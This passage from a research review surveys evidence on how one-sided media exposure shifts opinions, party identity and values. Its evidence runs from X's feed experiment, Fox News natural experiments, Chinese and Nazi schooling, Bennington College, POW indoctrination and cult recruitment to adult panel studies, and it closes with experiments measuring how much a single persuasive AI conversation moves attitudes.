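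Of the 4,965 people who completed that survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 had used the algorithmic one. The lottery therefore tested the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and of switching it off in the second.

| Answers after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
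|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's answers more conservative on all three measures. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the effect was 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved answers 0.02 SD, also in the conservative direction. The reported P-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for that effect, which rules out a shift back to the left of anything near 0.12 SD. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party, and the estimate for switching on was −0.004 SD.

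The table also provides some evidence that such effects don't keep accumulating. People new to the algorithm gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who had been using it all along, some of them presumably for years. If the effect had kept growing, the long-term users should have been further to the right. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, and those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and better educated.

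#### The accounts people went on following

X's algorithm slightly increased the share of both conservative and liberal posts in people's feeds. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in the chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The larger political change was in the sources of posts, with the share from news organisations falling from 26.7% to 11.3% and the share from political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%.

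The algorithm also changed which accounts users followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Gauthier and colleagues then worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, an increase of 60%, so turning the algorithm off would not have restored their old feed.

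Long-term users had already followed the accounts that the algorithm showed them, so they kept receiving those accounts' posts in chronological order after it was switched off. This would explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, and it is a real example of the feedback in the model of accumulation and decay.

The explanation is still an inference because no group in the experiment tried the algorithm for seven weeks and then gave it up. People who seek out a chronological feed may like to be in control, which may make them react differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues got the same results after reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences in personality. The data on followed accounts also come from a smaller sample of 2,387 people, only 556 of whom began on the chronological feed.

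Mostly Republicans and independents changed their views, while Democrats hardly did, though the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. One-sided content may therefore have moved people mainly toward views they already found agreeable, whereas the Fox viewers moved against their own side.

The final survey took place while people were still using their assigned feeds, so it can't show how quickly the effect would fade. Celia Díaz Catalán makes this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), noting that the effect could intensify or weaken over time. In the same collection of comments, Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be conservative content in that country and year, so the same system could lean left elsewhere.

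### Earlier experiments that found little

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence on feeds came from Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, worked with academics to alter users' feeds around the 2020 US election. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but Gauthier and colleagues report that users' political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Another experiment, on reshared posts, also had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

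In the same project, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources, reducing its share from 53.7% to 36.2%, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on fake news. Exposure to uncivil content fell from 3.15% to 2.81% and exposure to fake news from 0.76% to 0.55%. Attitudes, including hostility between parties, did not change.

All three experiments changed the feeds of people who had been on the platform for some time. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about X, the null results show that removing the algorithm does not undo any influence it already had, but leave open whether it had any. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether fit this reading fairly well, because those people also lost access to the accounts they followed. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election reduced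 self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the preregistered threshold for significance.

Hostility between parties can also change. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down in people's X feeds, which affected how they felt about the other party. The researchers in that experiment chose posts for their hostility, whereas X's own algorithm favours posts that get likes and comments.

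Another null result breaks the pattern because it came from adding a partisan source. In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Andrew Guess and colleagues recruited 1,037 Americans during the 2018 midterm campaign. According to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* (2021), they asked a third of participants to make Fox News their browser's homepage for a month and another third to do the same with the left-leaning HuffPost, and left the rest alone. They also encouraged people to change whom they followed on social media, and tracked about 19 million website visits.

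The new settings changed people's news consumption for at least eight weeks, and their knowledge of recent events rose briefly. After correcting for the number of outcomes they tested, Guess and colleagues found little evidence that opinions or feelings about the parties had changed. The dose was probably small, since people can click past a homepage in a second, whereas the CNN viewers watched hours of television and answered questions about it.

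Up to a year later, both the Fox group and the HuffPost group still trusted mainstream media less than the control group did. This was the only lasting effect among many outcomes, so it needs replication, but it suggests that partisan news can change which sources people believe without changing their opinions on any issue. People who trust mainstream news less may then be slower to accept its corrections.

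### Following progressive creators for five months

More recently, researchers have tested a source that people might actually grow fond of. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged most of them to follow five new video creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The creators came from one of three pools:

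- Mostly political creators, who commented on the news from a progressive and often partisan position. About 77% of their videos were political.
- Mostly apolitical creators, who made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities. A fellowship paid them to add about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos with a liberal message on policy, and about 20% of their output was political.
- Non-political creators, who served as a placebo.

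Recommendations alone had a modest effect on what people watched. The main results therefore concern people who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the creators' non-political content. They reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each creator between August and December. Typical videos lasted about 60 to 90 seconds, so they watched perhaps one or two hours in total, much less than the 23 hours of CNN.

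Around election time, people who followed either kind of progressive creator took policy positions about 0.1 SD more liberal than those of the placebo group. Part of this gap came from the placebo group moving to the right, probably because the quizzes led people to spend more time on platforms where conservative content was doing well that autumn. The progressive groups' answers also became more liberal on how the economic and political systems work in general. These "grand narratives" are broader than an opinion on one policy, but still closer to beliefs about the world than to core values.

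Followers of the political creators also became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris, and their warmth towards the parties shifted in the same direction. Political knowledge rose in all three groups, even among followers of non-political creators. Turnout and other forms of participation did not change.

By January 2025, most of the shifts in attitude had weakened. But when participants chose causes to receive a donation, both progressive groups still favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points (0.15 SD) more than the control groups did. Participants also kept watching their assigned creators after the payments ended, whereas the Fox viewers mostly stopped watching CNN.

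Of the sources in these trials, the apolitical creators most resemble an assistant that people use for everyday questions and that occasionally mentions politics. They changed policy views about as much as the political creators did, with far less political content. Followers rated them as more informative and trustworthy, and effects were largest among people who felt most connected to their creators. Similar progressive messages that Chmel and colleagues sent by text and email generally had smaller effects. Trust earned on other subjects seems to have carried over to politics, much as true statements made unfamiliar ones more credible in the laboratory.

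### Uncensored news in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied people who had received one-sided news for most of their lives. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had little effect because students seldom used it to look for politically sensitive news. Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, including by paying them to read the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students read much more foreign news, even after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and attitudes changed substantially and lastingly.

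Broockman and Kalla modeled their experiment on this one, but their participants went back to Fox. The difference may be that the students discovered a source they valued, whereas the Fox viewers never came to like CNN. In both countries, people rarely sought out the other side until someone paid them to. Kalla told CNN that viewers "don't want to engage in watching all sides". Being able to easily consult a second source is therefore weak protection for chatbot users if the chatbot is slanted.

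### How far the results can be trusted

Some participants in these experiments did not follow their assignment. On X, 85% said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the browser extension showed 89% compliance among those who installed it. Gauthier and colleagues compared everyone by assigned feed, which slightly dilutes the effect but avoids the bias of comparing only people who complied. In the CNN experiment, nobody told participants to stop watching Fox, and some may have recorded their usual programmes for later. The treatment therefore partly added CNN to Fox instead of replacing it, and its effects might have been larger if people had given Fox up.

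Payment can bias the results in either direction. Someone who expects a quiz watches more closely than someone with the television on during dinner, which inflates the measured effect. But people paid to follow a creator probably feel less attached to her than fans who found her themselves, so Chmel and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be a lower bound. Payment also affects who takes part. Broockman and Kalla warn that their results may not apply to Fox viewers who would refuse to watch CNN no matter how much they were paid, and these viewers may be the hardest to persuade.

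Surveys with dozens of questions will produce some statistically significant differences by chance, and newspapers tend to report the largest, so the 13-point shift among Fox viewers is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. Combining questions into one index avoids much of this problem, which makes the 0.12 SD result on X more reliable than any single answer in the table. Chmel and colleagues also used indexes and preregistered their hypotheses, but they applied one-tailed tests wherever they had predicted the direction, which made it easier to reach significance. Some of these researchers manage the fellowship that paid the apolitical creators, though those who do had no access to the study data.

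The Fox and homepage experiments could not reliably detect an effect as small as the one on X. The Fox experiment had 304 people in one group and 459 in the other, so a simple comparison has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 SD either way. The interval is about the same for the homepage experiment, which had roughly 346 people per group. Adjusting for people's earlier answers narrows these intervals, but finding "no change" in Fox viewers' attitudes to race or in homepage users' opinions is still compatible with a shift of 0.1 SD. The finding that party identification and hostility did not change on X is much firmer, because that estimate was very precise.

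All of these experiments except the Beijing study took place in the United States, which has two entrenched parties. Opinions might move further where people have weaker party loyalties, or on a new issue that the parties have not yet taken up. The American experiments also changed people's media use for at most five months. They can detect an effect and sometimes whether it fades, but they can't show what happens to someone who grows up with a source or relies on it for ten years.

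## Studies of exposure over years: broadcasting, schooling, close communities and stable values

Most evidence about one-sided exposure over years comes from natural experiments, in which a circumstance unrelated to people's opinions determines who is exposed. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to watch one television channel for ten years, or children to attend a propaganda school. Studies of prison camps, colleges and religious movements add cases where the pressure was much stronger than a broadcaster's. Together, these studies provide evidence on whether one-sided exposure changes identities and core values, which may change too slowly for a trial of a few weeks to detect.

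### How a natural experiment identifies a cause

Viewers of a conservative channel are more conservative than other people, but this may only be because conservatives choose to watch it. A natural experiment avoids this problem by comparing places where the channel's availability differed for reasons unrelated to residents' politics. Suppose two neighbouring towns vote alike, but one gets the channel four years earlier because its cable company happened to sign a contract sooner. If the towns then start to vote differently, the channel is the likely cause, provided that the company did not pick a town that was already becoming more conservative and that nothing else that could affect votes arrived with the channel.

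The gap between the towns understates the effect on viewers, because most residents never watch. If the Republican vote share differs by 0.5 percentage points, and the channel's arrival led an extra 10% of residents to watch it, then the Republican share among those extra viewers rose by about 0.5 / 0.10 = 5 points. Economists call the accident an "instrument" and the people who watch because of it "compliers". The 5-point estimate applies only to compliers, not to enthusiasts who would have bought a satellite dish to get the channel or to people who would never watch it.

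### Fox News and the vote

Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996 and reached about a fifth of American towns with cable by the 2000 presidential election. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting across 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. Access depended heavily on a town's cable company. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed with Fox early, carried the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%.

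Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. The towns that got Fox had not already been moving to the right, since access in 2000 did not predict how the vote changed from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996, before the channel existed. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting everyone who watched it at all in a given week. The estimate rose to 11% to 28% when they counted only people who watched for at least a full half hour. A later reanalysis, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), also finds a fairly large effect on compliers, the people who watched Fox because it was available in their town, but finds that the data provide little information about the effect on the rest of the population.

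The original records also contained errors. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places in the control group did have Fox on cable in 2000, and 25% of all control places had had it since 1998. With more accurate records, the estimated effect falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

Some of this effect may not reflect a deep change in beliefs or values. DellaVigna and Kaplan found signs that Fox brought new voters to the polls, especially conservatives in Democratic districts, who may have started voting without changing their minds about anything. They also found that Republican Senate candidates gained about 0.7 points in 2000, although Fox hardly covered most of those races, and concluded that the channel had caused a general ideological shift. But a voter who has come to like the Republican Party more will probably support its Senate candidate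 too, even if her ideology and values have not changed.

The effect on the vote was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000, but Fox was still on the air, so this does not show that the effect outlasts exposure.

### Channel numbers and party identity

By 2004, the great majority of cable subscribers could watch Fox, so comparing places with and without it no longer worked. Martin and Yurukoglu used channel numbers instead. People flipping through channels are more likely to stop at a low number, and Fox might be channel 25 in one place and 65 in another, largely because of the order in which local companies had added channels. Where Fox's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week, and this extra viewing raised the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by 0.3 points among those who watched more because of the lower number. Satellite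 subscribers, who all saw the same national line-up, did not watch more Fox in places where cable gave it a low number, so the channel numbers do not simply reflect local taste.

The extra 2.5 minutes of television a week is an average. It could mean that one person in a hundred watched for an extra four hours, which would make an effect on votes more plausible. The same method gave an imprecise estimate of about zero for the effect of the liberal channel MSNBC.

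Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which watching a channel moves people's ideology towards it, and their ideology in turn affects what they watch. This feedback can raise or remove the limit on how far effects accumulate. In their simulations, removing Fox from cable would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. Fox's audience grew over those years and its coverage moved further to the right, so the increase does not show that the effects of a constant dose accumulate. The later figures also require a long extrapolation, from a few minutes' difference in viewing to a country without Fox.

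*The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to 2020 and added surveys of about 661,000 Americans. From 2006–2008 onwards, lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation (SD) increased the share of people calling themselves Republicans by about 0.75 percentage points and moved policy positions to the right by about 0.01 SD. On the same scale, the change in identity is roughly 0.02 SD, so identity moved at least as much as policy views. The estimates are noisy, and most pass only a lenient test of statistical significance. The published version, *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024), concludes that Fox shifted both Americans' ideology and their partisan identity to the right.

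The channel-number data are the best evidence that slanted news can change an identity. Four weeks of CNN had no such effect on Fox viewers, and neither did seven weeks of X's algorithm on its users. The change in party identity appears about ten years after Fox was launched. It is tiny, but so is the difference in viewing that produced it. The effect on the presidential vote grew from about 0.4 points in 2008 to 0.6 in 2016 and then stopped growing. The model of accumulation and decay predicts this pattern for a steady push, although the push was not steady here.

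Slanted news also changed attitudes among people whose political identity stayed the same. *Media Slant and Public Policy Views* (Djourelova, Durante and colleagues, 2024) found that exposure to Fox made views on climate change, guns, abortion and immigration more conservative, and exposure to MSNBC made them more progressive, even among people with the same party and self-described ideology. *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* (Li and Martin, 2025) studied the Tea Party, a conservative faction that challenged mainstream Republicans in the 2010 primary elections. Fox did not clearly favour the faction until 2010. Where Fox had a low channel number, Tea Party candidates received more donations and more primary votes, while donations to other Republican candidates did not change.

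These gains came mainly from people who were already committed Republican donors and voters, so a strong party identity did not protect people from being influenced about what their party should stand for. Li and Martin suggest that voters rely more on what they hear in a primary because party labels can't help them choose among Republicans, many of whom are unknown. Research that measures only whether people change sides would miss this kind of influence.

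None of this work measured core values, and new opinions on guns or abortion are only weak evidence that those changed.

### Where local opinion strengthened or blocked the message

The same broadcast can have opposite effects on different audiences. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) found that Russian television in Ukraine persuaded viewers who were already sympathetic to Russia, while viewers who opposed Russia either did not change their views or turned further against it. The country became more polarised, and an average over both groups would hide much of the influence.

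Maja Adena and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015). After the Nazis took power, their radio propaganda increased anti-Semitic acts, including denunciations of Jews, most in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. In places where anti-Semitism had historically been weak, the propaganda had the opposite effect.

Fox's effect on the vote was largest in Democratic districts, but the channel could have gained many votes there without converting committed opponents. These districts had more people who were not already voting Republican, including conservatives who had seen little point in voting. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, perhaps because competing sources offset some of the slant.

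### Textbooks in China

Schools reach people earlier than most news does, and pupils can't opt out of lessons. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied a reform of Chinese textbooks that the government introduced province by province between 2004 and 2010, explicitly to shape young people's ideology. They used government documents to identify what officials wanted pupils to think and checked that the textbooks had changed accordingly. According to the paper's 2014 draft, they then surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University.

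Because the new books were introduced at different times in different provinces, their effect can be separated from other differences between younger and older students. Suppose that average trust in the government, on a 100-point scale, is 60 among the last students in one province to use the old books and 66 among the first to use the new ones. Over the same two years, it rises from 58 to 60 in a province that has not yet changed its books. The effect of the books is then (66 − 60) − (60 − 58) = 4 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that trust would have risen by the same amount in both provinces without the reform.

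The new curriculum often had the intended effect. Students who studied it held more positive views of how China is governed, had different views of democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. Evidence on whether their behaviour changed was mixed.

The result is impressive because changing a few courses made a measurable difference in an environment that was already heavily one-sided. The old curriculum was not neutral either, and students had the same television, newspapers and censored internet whichever books they used. But students at an elite university are unusually good at learning what examiners want, and some may have given the textbook answer without fully believing it. The survey also reached them only a few years after school, so it can't show whether their views lasted into middle age. Nor can it show whether their general standards changed along with their opinion of the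 government.

### Nazi schooling, sixty years later

In Nazi Germany, schools taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official handbook were about race. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for effects half a century later, using national surveys of Germans from 1996 and 2006 that included seven questions about Jews. They classified a respondent as a committed anti-Semite if the respondent gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

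By this definition, 3.6% of people born outside the 1930s were committed anti-Semites. The share was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s, after allowing for education and other characteristics. Older people were more anti-Semitic in general, but the gap was still 3.9 percentage points among people born before 1950. The 1930s group's average score across all seven questions was 0.35 points higher than everyone else's, which was 3.15.

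People born in the 1920s spent longer under Nazi education and held more hostile views of Jews on average. Committed anti-Semitism was more common among the women but not among the men. Voigtländer and Voth attribute the men's result to deaths in the war, because young fanatics often volunteered for Waffen-SS divisions that suffered very heavy losses. As evidence, they show that in places with more anti-Semitic activity, fewer men of this age survived to be surveyed.

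Anti-Semitism varied greatly with local history. Around 2000, just over 2% of people of all ages were committed anti-Semites in the third of districts where anti-Semitic parties had won the fewest votes between 1890 and 1912, compared with nearly 8% in the third where those parties had done best. The extra hostility of people who grew up under the Nazis was also greatest in the districts where these parties had done best. Differences in access to radio and cinema and in the strength of the local Nazi party explained much less, so Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was probably the most effective part of the programme.

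Children of the 1930s also experienced bombing, defeat and hunger, so differences between birth cohorts may not be due to indoctrination alone. But it is hard to see why hunger would produce more anti-Semitism specifically where voters had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, so the local pattern favours indoctrination as the explanation. The pattern does not separate the influence of teachers from that of parents, because children in those districts were more likely to hear the same message at home, and their families could repeat it long after the schools had stopped in 1945.

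This is the strongest case of lasting change from one-sided exposure, because the effects persisted for decades in a democracy that officially condemned anti-Semitism. Even so, around nine in ten people born in the most affected decade did not meet the definition of a committed anti-Semite when surveyed. This report also treats hostility to a group as an attitude rather than a value. Denying Jews equal rights is incompatible with valuing equality as a general standard, but the main measure did not test whether these people also ranked equality lower in other matters.

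### Bennington College

In the 1930s, the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb followed students at Bennington, a new women's college in rural Vermont. Most came from wealthy, conservative families, while their teachers were mostly young and supported Roosevelt's New Deal or positions to its left. Newcomb's *Personality and Social Change* (1943) reports the students' preferences in the 1936 presidential election, in which about two-thirds of their parents favoured the Republican, Alf Landon.

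| Preferred candidate, 1936 | First-year students | Second-year students | Third- and fourth-year students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landon (Republican) | 62% | 43% | 15% |
| Roosevelt (Democrat) | 29% | 43% | 54% |
| Socialist or Communist | 9% | 15% | 30% |

The table compares different students at one moment, so conservatives leaving the college early could have produced some of the pattern. But Newcomb also tested the same women repeatedly and found that individuals became less conservative. At Williams and Skidmore, which he used for comparison, new and older students differed less, which suggests that growing up in the Depression was not the whole explanation. Self-selection is also unlikely to explain the change, because although the families had picked an experimental college, their daughters arrived with politics close to their parents'.

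Information alone can't explain the results either, because all the students had much the same teachers, reading and campus debates, yet some hardly changed. The difference lay largely in their social lives. Newcomb asked students whom they would choose to represent the college at a national gathering, and those named most often tended to be less conservative. Students who stayed conservative were often isolated, or relied on a small group of friends or on their families for approval. One student told him she had been so anxious to be accepted that she adopted the community's politics.

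The direction of cause is partly uncertain, since popularity may have made students more liberal, but becoming liberal may also have made them popular. Friends also supply information, so social influence can't be fully separated from the influence of information. But the Bennington findings suggest that the lectures would not have had the same effect on students who did not care what the college thought of them.

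Newcomb returned to the women about 25 years later. In 1960, around 60% of them favoured Kennedy, the Democrat, although most women of similar background favoured Nixon. Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb surveyed them again for *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991). In the 1984 election, the Bennington women preferred the Democrat by about three to one, while other college-educated women of their age generally preferred the Republican.

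Four years of college had therefore changed the women's politics for half a century, but college was probably not the only cause. Many of them had married liberal men and made liberal friends, and those with conservative husbands were more likely to have moved back toward their earlier views. The college changed whom they wanted to live among, and those people then sustained their new views. Users of X who kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them are a much weaker example of the same process.

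### Prisoners of war

The American journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950 to describe Chinese programmes of political re-education. It came to mean a technique that could replace almost anyone's convictions against their will. The Korean War was close to a test of this idea. Chinese captors held thousands of American soldiers in camps, many for more than two years, and controlled their food, mail, news and conversation. When the war ended, 21 of the about 4,000 Americans who had survived captivity refused to go home.

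The US Army psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners of war in 1953 and described their indoctrination in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). The captors separated officers from their men, used informers to break up friendships, and held back letters that might have raised morale. They made prisoners attend lectures, discuss them in groups and write criticisms of themselves. Those who cooperated got better treatment. Many prisoners did small things their captors wanted, such as signing a peace petition, but Schein found few who had come to believe in communism. Much of what looked like conversion was compliance, and it mostly stopped once the pressure ended.

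Refusing to go home is an extreme test that misses smaller changes. Julius Segal, who also studied returning prisoners for the army, reported that many of them thought communism would not work in America but might be good for Asia. The lectures may have changed the prisoners' opinions about distant countries, about which they had few prior beliefs, without changing their national identity.

Chinese prisons put more intense pressure on individuals. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described interviews in Hong Kong with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through thought reform. Some had spent years in a cell with other prisoners who demanded confessions day and night. Lifton called the control of everything a person sees, hears and says "milieu control", and considered it the most basic feature of thought reform. Many of his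 subjects came out confused and shaken, and some kept a little sympathy for their captors' worldview, but very few of the Westerners remained converts after returning to their old surroundings. Lifton could interview only people who had left China, so he would have missed anyone whose conversion led them to stay.

### Recruits to the Unification Church

In the 1970s, newspapers and worried parents accused new religious movements of brainwashing young people. One of these movements, the Unification Church (the "Moonies"), invited potential recruits to residential workshops with lectures, shared meals and a lot of friendly attention. The sociologist Eileen Barker used the records of its workshops near London for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Of the 1,017 people who attended one in 1979, about 10% joined as full-time members. Most of them soon left, and at most 5% of the original group were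 still full-time members two years later.

Marc Galanter found a similar rate in the United States, where 9 of 104 workshop guests joined. Compared with those who dropped out, the guests who joined felt closer to the group and had weaker ties to people outside the church. John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who observed the movement's first American converts in the early 1960s, also found that people usually joined after forming friendships with members.

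These figures show that the technique was not irresistible. They also show strong self-selection, since people who accepted an invitation to a religious workshop were already more interested than most, and the great majority still declined to join. Barker found little evidence that recruits were especially weak or suggestible, and some of the most obviously vulnerable guests did not join or did not stay.

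But 10% is a high success rate for an invitation to give up one's job and home, and even a low recruitment rate wouldn't show that life in the group had little effect on those who stayed. Members lived, worked and often married within the movement for years, and their beliefs, identity and daily priorities plainly differed from those they had held before. Because they weren't randomly assigned to the movement, it is hard to say how much it changed them and how much it attracted people who were already looking for such a life.

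### How stable adults' opinions are

Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, help show how often lasting change happens in ordinary adult life, outside prison camps and religious communes. Many people give different answers from one interview to the next. An answer may change because the person has changed her mind, or because of her mood, a recent news story or a careless reading of the question.

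Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to tell these apart with three interviews. Suppose a woman rates a policy 2 out of 7 in 2006 and 5 in 2008. If she really changed her mind, the best guess for 2010 is her latest answer, 5. If she has a settled opinion and her answers vary around it, the 2006 answer is as informative as the 2008 one, and the best guess is their average, 3.5. Leaving out some constants, the prediction for a whole sample is:

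third answer = φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer

The best-fitting value of φ is close to 1 if people update their views and keep the changes, and close to 0.5 if they have settled dispositions. If φ were 0.8, the prediction for this woman would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, an American survey that interviewed the same people three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. The results were complex but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than active updating. Most changes between interviews did not last. Lasting change was more common among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues. A refined version of the test, covering more than 500 questions, favoured settled dispositions more strongly.

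*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) challenges the conclusion that lasting change is rare after the formative years. It points out that this conclusion comes from short panels, while long-running ones have increasingly found changes after major life transitions. Using six long-running panels, it proposes a model that combines early imprinting with a continuing possibility of change. The two positions are largely compatible, because a four-year panel will observe few people in the year when they become parents or emigrate, and most of its members may well have settled opinions for the time being.

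The test also cannot detect a change that is the same for everyone. If every person in the country moved one point to the right between the first and second interviews and stayed there, the differences between people would be unchanged. The constants in the equation would absorb the shift, and φ would still be 0.5. The test could therefore miss a slow drift caused by a one-sided source that everyone uses.

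Stable answers also don't prove that opinions would resist a change of surroundings, because most adults keep roughly the same friends, work and news sources from year to year. If Broockman and Kalla are right that a favourite network replenishes its viewers' beliefs, those viewers' opinions would look stable in a panel but would depend on continued exposure.

There is less evidence about core values. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley, 2016) measured the values in Schwartz's model in a national sample of New Zealanders over three years. People who ranked high on a value at the start generally still ranked high at the end. This fits the view that values are stable in ordinary life, but it does not show what years of one-sided information would do to them.

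### Conditions under which deep change occurred

The cases differ in how old the people were, how much their surroundings were controlled, how much social reward they got for agreeing, and how long the exposure lasted.

| Case | Age | Control of surroundings | Reward for agreeing | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi schooling | Children | Very high | Approval of teachers and peers | Up to 12 years |
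| Bennington | About 18 to 22 | Moderate | Friends and prestige | Up to 4 years |
| Korean War camps | Mostly young adults | Very high | Food and mail, from an enemy | Up to about 3 years |
| Church workshops | Mostly twenties | High, but guests could leave | Warmth from strangers | Days or weeks |
| Fox News | Mostly adults | Low | Little from the channel itself | Years |

Controlling the whole environment was not enough to produce deep change, and may not have been necessary. The prisoners in Korea had far less access to other views than the students at Bennington, who could read any newspaper and went home for the holidays, yet the students changed much more. A likely reason is that the students wanted to belong to the group influencing them. The captors in Korea could reward prisoners with food, but a prisoner who agreed too readily lost the respect of the other Americans.

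The effect of youth is harder to isolate. The German, Chinese and Bennington studies all concern young people, and only the German one could compare them with people who first experienced the same regime as adults. Lasting changes in Kiley and Vaisey's panels were also more common among the young. But Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007) that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans after reunification, and that the difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. They estimated that the gap would take one to two generations to close. The result can't be attributed to information alone, because East Germans had also lived with communist institutions, but it suggests that many years of exposure can partly offset the effect of age.

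The woman with the news assistant would get years of exposure but few of the other conditions. She is an adult, she can talk to her neighbours, and she probably cares less about the assistant's approval than the Bennington students cared about each other's. A child who learned history from the same assistant for ten years would be in conditions closer to those at school, particularly if her classmates and teachers used it too and none of them knew it was leaving anything out.

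## Experiments with a single, openly persuasive AI conversation

Broadcasters and textbooks give everyone the same message, but a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Most experiments on AI persuasion test this ability in a single conversation where the AI openly argues for one position. They measure how much the conversation changes an attitude or belief, and sometimes how quickly the change fades. These are the two main quantities in the model of accumulation and decay. The experiments provide little evidence about core values or identity, because they mostly measure views on the policy, candidate or theory just discussed.

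### The standard design

The three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* involved 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each participant first rated their agreement with three statements about one issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to a written conversation with an AI instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again, and the researchers compared the two groups' ratings, adjusting for the earlier ones. In some experiments, researchers asked for the ratings a third time weeks or months later.

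Only minutes separate the first two ratings, so outside events can't explain much of the change. A bigger concern is that the AI's aim is usually obvious, so people may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. The third rating reduces this concern, because few people would still be trying to please the researchers months later.

### How far one conversation moves people

The average effect in *Levers* was 9.4 points on the 100-point scale, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effects were 15.9 and 26.5 points.

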